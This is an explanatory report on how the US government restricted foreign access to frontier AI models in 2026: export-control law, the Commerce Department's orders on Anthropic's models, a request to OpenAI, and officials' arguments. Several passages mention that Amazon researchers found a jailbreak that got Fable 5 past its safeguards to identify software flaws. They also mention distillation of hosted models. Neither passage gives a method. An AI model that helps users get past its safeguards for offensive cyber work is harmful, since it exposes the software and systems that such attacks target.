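# Government Directives on Foreign Access to Frontier AI Services, and Where They Conflict with Commercial Interests

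## How frontier AI is supplied abroad and how governments direct it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell these models as online services to customers in much of the world. Until recently, developers chose their foreign customers largely for business reasons. In 2026, governments began to issue directives, which are instructions to a provider about whom it may or should serve abroad. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In October, China proposed its own export rules for AI technology. How much a directive can achieve depends a good deal on what the provider sends abroad.

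### What crosses the border

Suppose an engineer in Nairobi types a question, or prompt, into a chatbot. Her device encrypts the prompt and sends it, with a key that identifies her account, to a server that the provider owns or rents, perhaps in Virginia. The server checks the account and may run the prompt through a filter for forbidden requests, such as help with a cyberattack. It then converts the prompt into numbers and processes them using the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The model generates the answer a fragment of a word at a time. The answer may go through another filter, and it reaches her within seconds.

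Hosted access is the use of a model over the internet while the model stays on the provider's servers. Users reach it through an app or an API (a programming interface that lets other software send prompts). An engineer in Nairobi who uses a model this way receives only text, not the weights, which would let anyone with enough computing power run a copy without the developer. The text can still matter, because it may contain a working attack on a piece of software, and a large enough collection of answers can help train a rival model, a practice called distillation.

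A provider can make a fair guess at a user's location from the network address a prompt came from and the country of the payment card, though the guess can be wrong if the user routes traffic through another country. Neither shows citizenship, so the provider cannot use them to tell a Canadian nurse in Texas from an American colleague. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in June because it cannot reliably sort its users by nationality.

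### The vocabulary of export control

Nationality matters because the order was based on export law. Export controls are laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign recipients. For civilian technology with military uses, the main US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the detailed rules under ECRA, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and runs the licensing. An item can fall under the EAR and still need no licence for most buyers. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

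Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, exports include electronic transmissions out of the country and some events in which nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. "Release" means revealing the technology by letting someone inspect it or by talking or writing about it. In an example from the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a firm that shares infrared camera technology with a Chinese national in the United States may need the same licence it would need to send the technology to China.

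A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, along with any organisation not formed under US law. The deemed-export rule affects employers most often, and the licensing procedure suits them. *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limits each application to one person and requires the employer to attach a passport copy, a résumé and a plan for keeping the technology from people without authorisation. BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users and the employer accepts its conditions, which normally include a yearly report. This process is manageable for a laboratory with a dozen foreign engineers but would not be for an online service with hundreds of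 millions of users.

BIS usually publishes changes to its rules, but it can also send a single company a private "is-informed letter" saying that specified exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public rulemaking. The law firm Miller & Chevalier has noted BIS's increasing use of such letters in recent years. Before 2026, their main use in AI policy was to control chip exports. For example, BIS used them to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed for China to comply with the controls then in force. Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth, according to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says the letters often precede broader public restrictions. The June order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter,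 although lawyers dispute whether hosted access is an export.

### Four routes to a foreign user

The Nairobi engineer used the developer's own service, which is the route that gives a government the most control. One company runs the service, so a government can cut off further answers by sending that company an order, though no one can take back answers that users have already received. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the models were unavailable within hours.

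Many businesses buy frontier models through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, resells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. The reseller holds the contract, billing and identity records, and the developer may not know who the end user is. A government can still stop the service, but it must decide whether to order the reseller or the developer to do so. If it orders one reseller to stop, customers can move to another. If it orders the developer to stop, the developer must be able to withdraw the model from every reseller, and each reseller must then identify the customers covered by the order. The problem gets worse when a foreign software firm sells a product built on the model.

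A provider may also place a copy of the weights in a data centre abroad, for faster answers or cheaper electricity, or because the law in a customer's country requires its data to stay there. Users still receive only text, but the weights and the chips that run them have crossed a border. If the provider's own staff control the machines, the home government can order them to switch the copy off. If a foreign company runs the site, the home government depends on that company's cooperation, or on its need for something more from the United States, such as software keys. Under the EAR, if a licence requirement takes effect after software has been delivered, any later key that renews the right to use it also needs a licence.

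Controls on chips give the US government more leverage, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them in November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, which is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence requirement can also apply after delivery. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer, so a data centre operator can need a licence for how it uses the chips even if it had no part in importing them. The rule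 also affects access to models, because exporters must consider whether the data centre's other customers are training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Fewer export controls apply to the weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule removed the entry for weights from the control list. No entry on the list now specifically covers a developer copying its weights to Norway, for example, though BIS could try to restrict the transfer by letter.

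Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a government can do almost nothing to stop foreign access after release. Within days of launch, copies may be on machines in dozens of countries. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to most software and technology that the owner has made public without limits on further sharing, and posting it on an open website counts as making it public. A government that objects can try to prevent publication or press the developer about the next version, but it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

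### From order to inducement

Governments can direct companies in much milder ways than the June letter. That letter was a binding order. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to threaten criminal and civil penalties. The November chip rule is just as binding, but it applies to everyone in the trade, and companies could read it before it took effect.

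Under a licence condition, a company can either accept the government's terms and make the sale or forgo the sale. In January 2026, the United States eased its policy on some chip sales to China. The terms, published in the Federal Register, limited total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its own users to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A licence can also be part of a bargain. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for concessions.

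Informal requests have no legal force. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was offering its new models first to a small group of partners. The company had told officials which partners were taking part, and it called the arrangement a short-term step.

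Governments also try to widen foreign access to AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, summarised in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), calls for exporting the full American range of AI products, from hardware to models and standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". A government can pursue such a goal by changing a company's incentives, whereas an order overrides them. It can subsidise a sale the developer would otherwise have passed over, for instance with a low-interest loan to the foreign buyer. It can also act as a broker and negotiate access for a friendly country as part of a larger deal over chips or investment.

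The same office may restrict foreign access to AI while also promoting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which also affirms a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) BIS also applies diplomatic pressure, warning in the rule itself that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

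### Why a request can bind

A company that refuses a request breaks no law. Whether it can afford to refuse is another matter. Say that doing what officials ask would cost the company an amount *c*. If it refuses, officials will issue an order with probability *p*, and the order would cost it *L*. A company that looks only at the money will go along whenever

*c* < *p* × *L*.

To use invented figures, if delaying a foreign launch costs a company $50 million and an order that takes the model off the market costs it $1 billion, a one-in-ten chance of the order is enough to make delaying less expensive, because the expected loss from refusing is $100 million. The is-informed letter makes the threat more believable because officials can send one without a public process, and it increases the threatened loss because they can word it broadly.

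Rozenshtein relays an account of the June order from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks says the administration learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5 or pull the model. By his account, Anthropic refused and the order followed. Anthropic regards the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor. The developer that agreed to a limited launch on 26 June had seen a competitor receive this order two weeks earlier, but outsiders can't tell how much that influenced its decision.

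The threat has limits. A long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes, so an order also carries risks for the government that issues it. People can also challenge an order in court, as one of Anthropic's customers soon did. A request gives a judge much less to review, which may be part of its appeal to officials.

All this makes it hard for outsiders to tell who decided what. A company's commercial preference is the choice of customers, countries and timing it would make for business reasons without government direction, and that choice is sometimes cautious. A developer short of chips, or worried about lawsuits, may want a slow foreign launch anyway and be happy to let officials take the blame. Cases where the government and the company want the same thing therefore show little about who is in charge, so the cases to examine are those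 where they want different things. When that happens, which of them decides who gets access, and with what results?

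## What the United States ordered and asked for in 2026

American officials were trying to influence who could use Anthropic's strongest models about six weeks before they issued any order. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company thought it too dangerous for general sale and offered it only through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive cybersecurity. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 more.

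Late that month, the White House told the company that it opposed the plan. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials were worried about misuse. They had some reason to worry, because a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The White House was also concerned as a customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, was already using the model, and officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work.

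The objection was a request, and Anthropic faced no legal penalty for ignoring it. It seems to have delayed the expansion without shrinking it. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many organisations as officials had objected to, after several weeks of work with the government and others. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The access was to Mythos Preview, not its successor, Mythos 5, which launched a week later. It is unclear whether officials dropped their objection or Anthropic found a way to satisfy it.

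### The executive order of 2 June

On the day of that expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, after weeks of infighting within the administration over how strict it should be. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA would use this process to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

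Over the same 60 days, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump did not say whether a foreign company or government could be a trusted partner, and the order has no rule about foreign customers.

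Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. It therefore does not promise developers that they can launch without permission, though a developer could easily have read it that way. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

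### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the is-informed letter, a binding order.

Lutnick did not ban exports outright. He told Anthropic that until further notice it had to apply for an individual licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the words of a copy that Bloomberg obtained. The requirement covered five kinds of event in export law:

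- an export, which sends the item out of the United States;
- a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, which passes it to a new user or a new use within one foreign country;
- a deemed export, which reveals it to a foreign person inside the United States;
- a deemed reexport, which reveals it abroad to someone from a third country, for example to an Indian engineer working in Germany.

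The order made no exception for allies, so a British hospital needed a licence just as a Chinese laboratory did. Because Lutnick listed destinations as well as persons, the order also seems to cover an American citizen using Fable 5 on a trip to Paris. It covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, even those working at its American offices. Anthropic and most newspapers said the order covered "foreign nationals", which is slightly too broad, because a Brazilian with US permanent residence is a foreign national in ordinary speech but not a foreign person under the export rules.

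According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation aimed at foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter described the danger only in general terms, as a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. It gave no specific finding to explain why that danger had arisen three days after the launch.

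The directive explained how to apply for a licence, so in principle Anthropic could have kept serving foreigners with permission, but a procedure that required a separate application for each person was unworkable for a mass-market service.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same evening. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this was the only way to be sure of complying, and that its other models would stay available. An order about foreigners cut off all users because of how an online service identifies them.

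Lutnick's order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users by location, which does not show citizenship. If the order had restricted only foreign destinations, such blocking would have been enough, and most Americans would have kept the service. Business accounts were even harder to screen, because a company may hold one contract and one access key for thousands of employees, and its software may pass along prompts from customers Anthropic has never dealt with. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, soon sued to overturn the order.

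Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but users could easily have lied. Checking documents would have taken weeks, and the order took effect at once. Serving even one foreigner by mistake risked what Lutnick called "prompt criminal and civil penalties", while the company would lose only some revenue and goodwill if it wrongly blocked an American. Because no filter is perfect, the penalties pushed the company further towards a complete shutdown.

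The political scientist Andrew Reddie remarks in passing, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make the order's effects visible to American customers. Anthropic might have been able to sort Mythos 5's users by nationality within days, since the model had only a few known users. But those users were organisations that employ foreigners, and when the government began to relax the order two weeks later, it exempted those employees instead of asking anyone to screen them out. That suggests officials also came to see sorting people by nationality as impractical.

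### Two accounts of the hours before

Both sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of its safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government. The two sides disagree about what happened next and how serious the finding was.

According to officials, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. David Sacks says it refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and other, unnamed officials have described a similar exchange. Two days after the letter, Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that one of them told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem had damaged the government's trust. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after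 a two-week government standoff*, writes that Politico also reported requests that Anthropic voluntarily take Fable 5 off the market.

Anthropic said in a statement that evening that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company called the order a misunderstanding. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received approval to go ahead.

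That last claim is hard to reconcile with an official's comment, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models" without success. The two accounts could both be true if one office had approved the launch while another wanted it stopped. They could also refer to different days, since the official did not make clear whether the attempt came before or after 9 June.

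Officials probably did ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Several people in or near the government say so, and the company's statement of 12 June and its longer account of 30 June neither mention nor deny such a request. It is much less clear how Anthropic answered. If it asked to see the evidence first, it may have thought it was negotiating, while officials worried about a cyberattack may have taken the answer as a refusal. There may also have been very little time to talk, because the person close to Anthropic says the administration contacted the company on the same Friday as the letter, which would mean the government went from a request to a binding order in a single day.

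### How access came back

Talks began almost immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part. Lutnick also held regular calls with the company. The models stayed off for another eleven days.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that narrowed the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Every other restriction remained, including the one on Fable 5.

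Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials were worried about who was using the models rather than how much they could do. Officials could check Mythos 5's short list of users, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public. The letter also based access on a person's employer instead of their nationality, which had been the test on 12 June. A Canadian could now use Mythos 5 at an approved American utility but not at a utility in Toronto.

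Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right in the letter to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and launches for the models.

The third letter came on 30 June and ended the licence requirement for both models (GigaLaw, *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*, summarising a New York Times report). The order had lasted 18 days. Lutnick said he was lifting it because Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments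 or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The commitments are voluntary in form, but Anthropic made them to a department that had just taken its two newest models off the market.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with the cloud resellers to follow. Foreign users of Mythos 5 did not get it back at the same time, although the legal barrier had gone. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, "domestic and international". Bove's article describes the result as a return to the position before the order, which is true only of Fable 5.

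From 30 June no published order prevented Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 to a hospital in Seoul, but the company continued to coordinate its foreign expansion with officials. It surely did so partly out of its own caution, since it had restricted Mythos models before any government told it to. It may also have wanted to avoid a fourth letter.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, OpenAI agreed to give a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 first. The government limited access to the model without issuing an order.

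The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. They said they were asking because the model had capabilities similar to those of Mythos. This was the first time US officials had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and had expected to launch in stages, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

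Lutnick discussed the launch with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. He wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, a source told Axios. His concern makes sense if the person close to Anthropic was right that the government had approved Fable 5 before launch, because one office's approval gives a developer little protection when another office can still step in.

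Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that about 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. On the same day, Lutnick's second letter opened Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions. OpenAI's new model, limited by an informal request, therefore had fewer users than Mythos 5 had under a relaxed binding order, although Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone. The request to OpenAI did not single out foreign customers, since it shut out almost every American one too. The government's choice of partners alone decided whether any foreign company was among the 20.

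OpenAI planned to add more companies to the preview the following week and to launch broadly within weeks. It said officials supported this plan unless the extra testing raised concerns. Altman had told employees that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks after the preview. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so for a few days its developer, which had received an order, offered its new general-purpose model worldwide while OpenAI, which had cooperated from the start, still limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

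### From July to December

The Commerce Department did not reimpose its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second half of the year, and no similar order against another model has become public. The lack of a public order is limited evidence that none was issued, because is-informed letters are private. The June letter became known within hours only because Anthropic had to explain why its models were no longer available. A letter about a model that had not yet launched could stay secret for much longer, and so could a request to delay a foreign launch.

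Foreign organisations gained one indirect route to Mythos 5 on 21 August, when Anthropic began letting business customers on its Enterprise plan use the model to scan their own software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Mythos 5 searches the customer's code for flaws, and the customer receives a list of findings with suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model directly. Anthropic announced no nationality condition, so a German manufacturer with an Enterprise plan would appear to qualify. The company was also working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

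Lutnick's order in the June letter restricted who could use the models, while Anthropic's scanning tool restricts what users can get out of one. Nationality matters less with the tool because a customer who receives only a patch can't easily use the model for an attack.

Direct access has opened more slowly, and mainly for Americans. In August, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing with the US government and planned to let more vetted security teams use Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that a newer version, Mythos 5.2, had become available on Amazon's cloud for US government work. US public-sector teams can use it once they pass Anthropic's checks and meet further requirements. They can also use Mythos there for work covered by US arms-export rules, which approved customers could not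 do in any other region of Amazon's cloud.

Foreign organisations with direct access to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.2 are much harder to identify. Anthropic's announcements do not name any. NATO and ENISA are the best-known foreign users of a Mythos model, but the reports about them concern Mythos Preview and date from before the June order. Organisations from more than 15 countries joined Glasswing in June, and some may since have moved to the newer models. Glasswing partners often have good reason not to disclose which tools search their systems for weaknesses, so the lack of names does not show that no foreign organisation has access.

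The government now has a standing procedure, though outsiders know little about it. Around the start of August, officials completed the voluntary framework required by the June order, and White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day government review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who had used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from across the administration would take part, rather than a single agency. That may reduce the risk of one office approving a model that another then stops, or it may just give more people a chance to object.

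The White House decided to show the framework's text only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that other developers and allied governments would have to guess at its contents. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, listed whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments as one of those questions. A ministry in Tokyo or Warsaw that wants early access to a new model therefore cannot tell whether the developer is allowed to provide it.

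On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed another voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised safety policies, outside audits and internal controls on their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to set deadlines. The companies are to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and a committee of each company's board should have reviewed its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the deadlines the White House announced concerns which foreigners the companies may serve.

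## The case for restricting foreign access

Officials who want to restrict foreign access have made four separate arguments, scattered across Lutnick's letters, social media posts, testimony to Congress and anonymous remarks to reporters. All four support reducing the number of foreign users, but they apply to different people. Concern about hackers is a reason to exclude anyone whose identity the provider hasn't checked, wherever that person lives, while concern about China's military gives no direct reason to refuse a Danish bank.

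### A weapon in the wrong hands

David Sacks based his defence of the June order on Anthropic's own description of its models. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, he pointed out that the company had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation. He found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could then regard a jailbreak that made such a weapon usable as minor. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

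- The model can find and exploit software flaws well enough to do serious damage.
- Attackers and defenders use the same ability, so the harm depends on who has it.
- Some attackers will get past the safeguards.
- The provider does not know who most of its users are.

If all four premises are true, the only dependable protection is to limit the model to vetted users. Officials thought the jailbreak had proved the third premise. Lawrence reports that, according to the officials, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, anyone with the right prompt could use abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

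Anthropic considered the exposed flaws minor and replied that other public models could also find them. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and executives supported Anthropic in an open letter, which named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 as capable of the same work. The article adds that nobody knows how to build a model that can't be jailbroken. People who favour restriction can argue from this that if safeguards will always fail against someone, it matters more who the users are. The comparison with other models is a stronger objection to their case, because refusing Fable 5 to foreigners protects little if they can get the same help elsewhere. Sacks answered only that the government and the company that reported the jailbreak both thought it serious. The public evidence does not show how much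 a jailbroken Fable 5 added to what attackers already had.

A more modest version of the argument supports only a temporary restriction. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Once an agency has patched a flaw, no model can help an attacker exploit it there. This reasoning is consistent with Lutnick's announcement on 30 June that he was withdrawing the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

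The order shut out allies as well as adversaries. Two days later, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The best argument for including allies is the risk of diversion, which Lutnick mentioned in the June letter. A Chinese intelligence officer could rent a server in Frankfurt and sign up in the name of a small German firm, and an order that exempted Germany would let him in. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Axios that the security concerns "affect both the United States and our allies".

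Lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) think the risk from foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, but they call it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The risk of diversion is a good reason not to exempt whole countries, but it hardly justifies refusing a Canadian ministry that Anthropic could identify as easily as an American utility. Yet when Lutnick relaxed the order for named organisations on 26 June, he chose only American ones.

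### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can use distillation to gain some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of doing this on an industrial scale, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both told a House committee that they detected such activity from China, ASIS International reports.

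The argument depends on copying a model being much cheaper than inventing one, and on the copy itself being dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) distinguishes three harms. A foreign competitor benefits from American research without paying for it, an adversary's military and intelligence services may gain new abilities, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Kratsios warned that copiers can deliberately remove those safeguards.

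FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation lets China get around US controls on AI chips. Those controls are meant to make it hard to train a frontier model from scratch, and a company that trains its model on an American model's answers can skip some of that work. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, former National Security Council official David Feith (2026) called distillation attacks "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and complained that the administration had only named and shamed the culprits.

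Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously. The bill would create a public list of attackers, authorise sanctions against them, and let the government put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. Huizenga describes these attacks as "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion" in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*.

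The bill targets those who copy models and would leave American companies free to serve other foreigners. The distillation argument seems to justify little more than that. Copying a model takes a large volume of answers, so a provider has some chance of spotting the accounts responsible and closing them. Supporters of a wider block could reply that a determined copier will spread its prompts over many accounts in many countries. Even so, cutting off every engineer in Nairobi would be a disproportionate way to stop a few Chinese laboratories. Developers also have their own reasons to act, since cheap copies could take their customers, so officials and companies mostly want the same thing on this point.

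### Keeping a lead over China

Feith gave the Senate committee the fullest version of the third argument on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter. He assumes that advanced AI will strengthen a country's military and its government's power over its own people. The United States is ahead, and he thinks the time it can gain by staying ahead is worth more than the sales it would lose. He expects computing power to decide the contest and cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

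Most of Feith's testimony was about chips, but part of his reasoning also applies to hosted models. He objected that Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia or Virginia over the internet, which gave China most of the strategic benefit even though the chips never moved. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to such access, has sponsors in both parties, including the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supports the bill on the ground that using a controlled chip through the cloud should be treated like receiving one physically. By the same logic, a missile designer in Chengdu benefits when Fable 5 corrects his code, even though the model's weights are still in Virginia.

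Feith also rejects the common objection that strict export controls conflict with light regulation at home. He argues that free enterprise has never required selling the most sensitive technology to hostile powers: "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union." To another common objection, that controls push China to develop its own technology, he replies that China came to dominate solar power, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls. Those examples show that China would seek self-reliance anyway, but not that controls add nothing to the effort.

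The lead over China may be short. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January that it was about six months at the frontier. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but only if restrictions start early.

This argument supports a much narrower policy than the June order. Feith wanted American companies to sell chips, cloud services and models to trusted partners worldwide and withhold them from China. His testimony also shows that the administration has applied the argument unevenly. He listed its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China among the signs that US policy had drifted.

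### Who gets scarce computing capacity

Hosted models run on a limited number of chips, so when demand exceeds supply, users wait longer or the provider limits their use. Officials opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview in April partly for this reason. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that Sacks and others believed the company had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more, but the new capacity would take time to arrive.

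In a hypothetical case where Anthropic's chips can run 1,000 large security scans at once and 50 organisations run 15 each, a quarter of the capacity is free. Adding 70 organisations that also run 15 each would raise demand to 1,800 scans, so some organisations would have to wait. The officials think the National Security Agency and American power companies should not have to wait while they are still looking for security flaws in their own systems.

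Anthropic denied there was a shortage. Its spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "Compute is not a constraint". Neither side gave figures. The company's large expansion of access in June fits its account better than the officials', though it may have gained capacity in the intervening weeks.

Even if there was a shortage, that alone would not justify restricting foreign customers, because a retailer in Ohio uses as much computing as one in Lyon. It would justify restricting them only if the American government owes its own defenders priority, a premise most governments would probably accept about themselves. But an agency that needs guaranteed capacity can also reserve it by contract, as large cloud customers do, and then it doesn't matter to the agency whom else the provider serves.

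### Acting within hours

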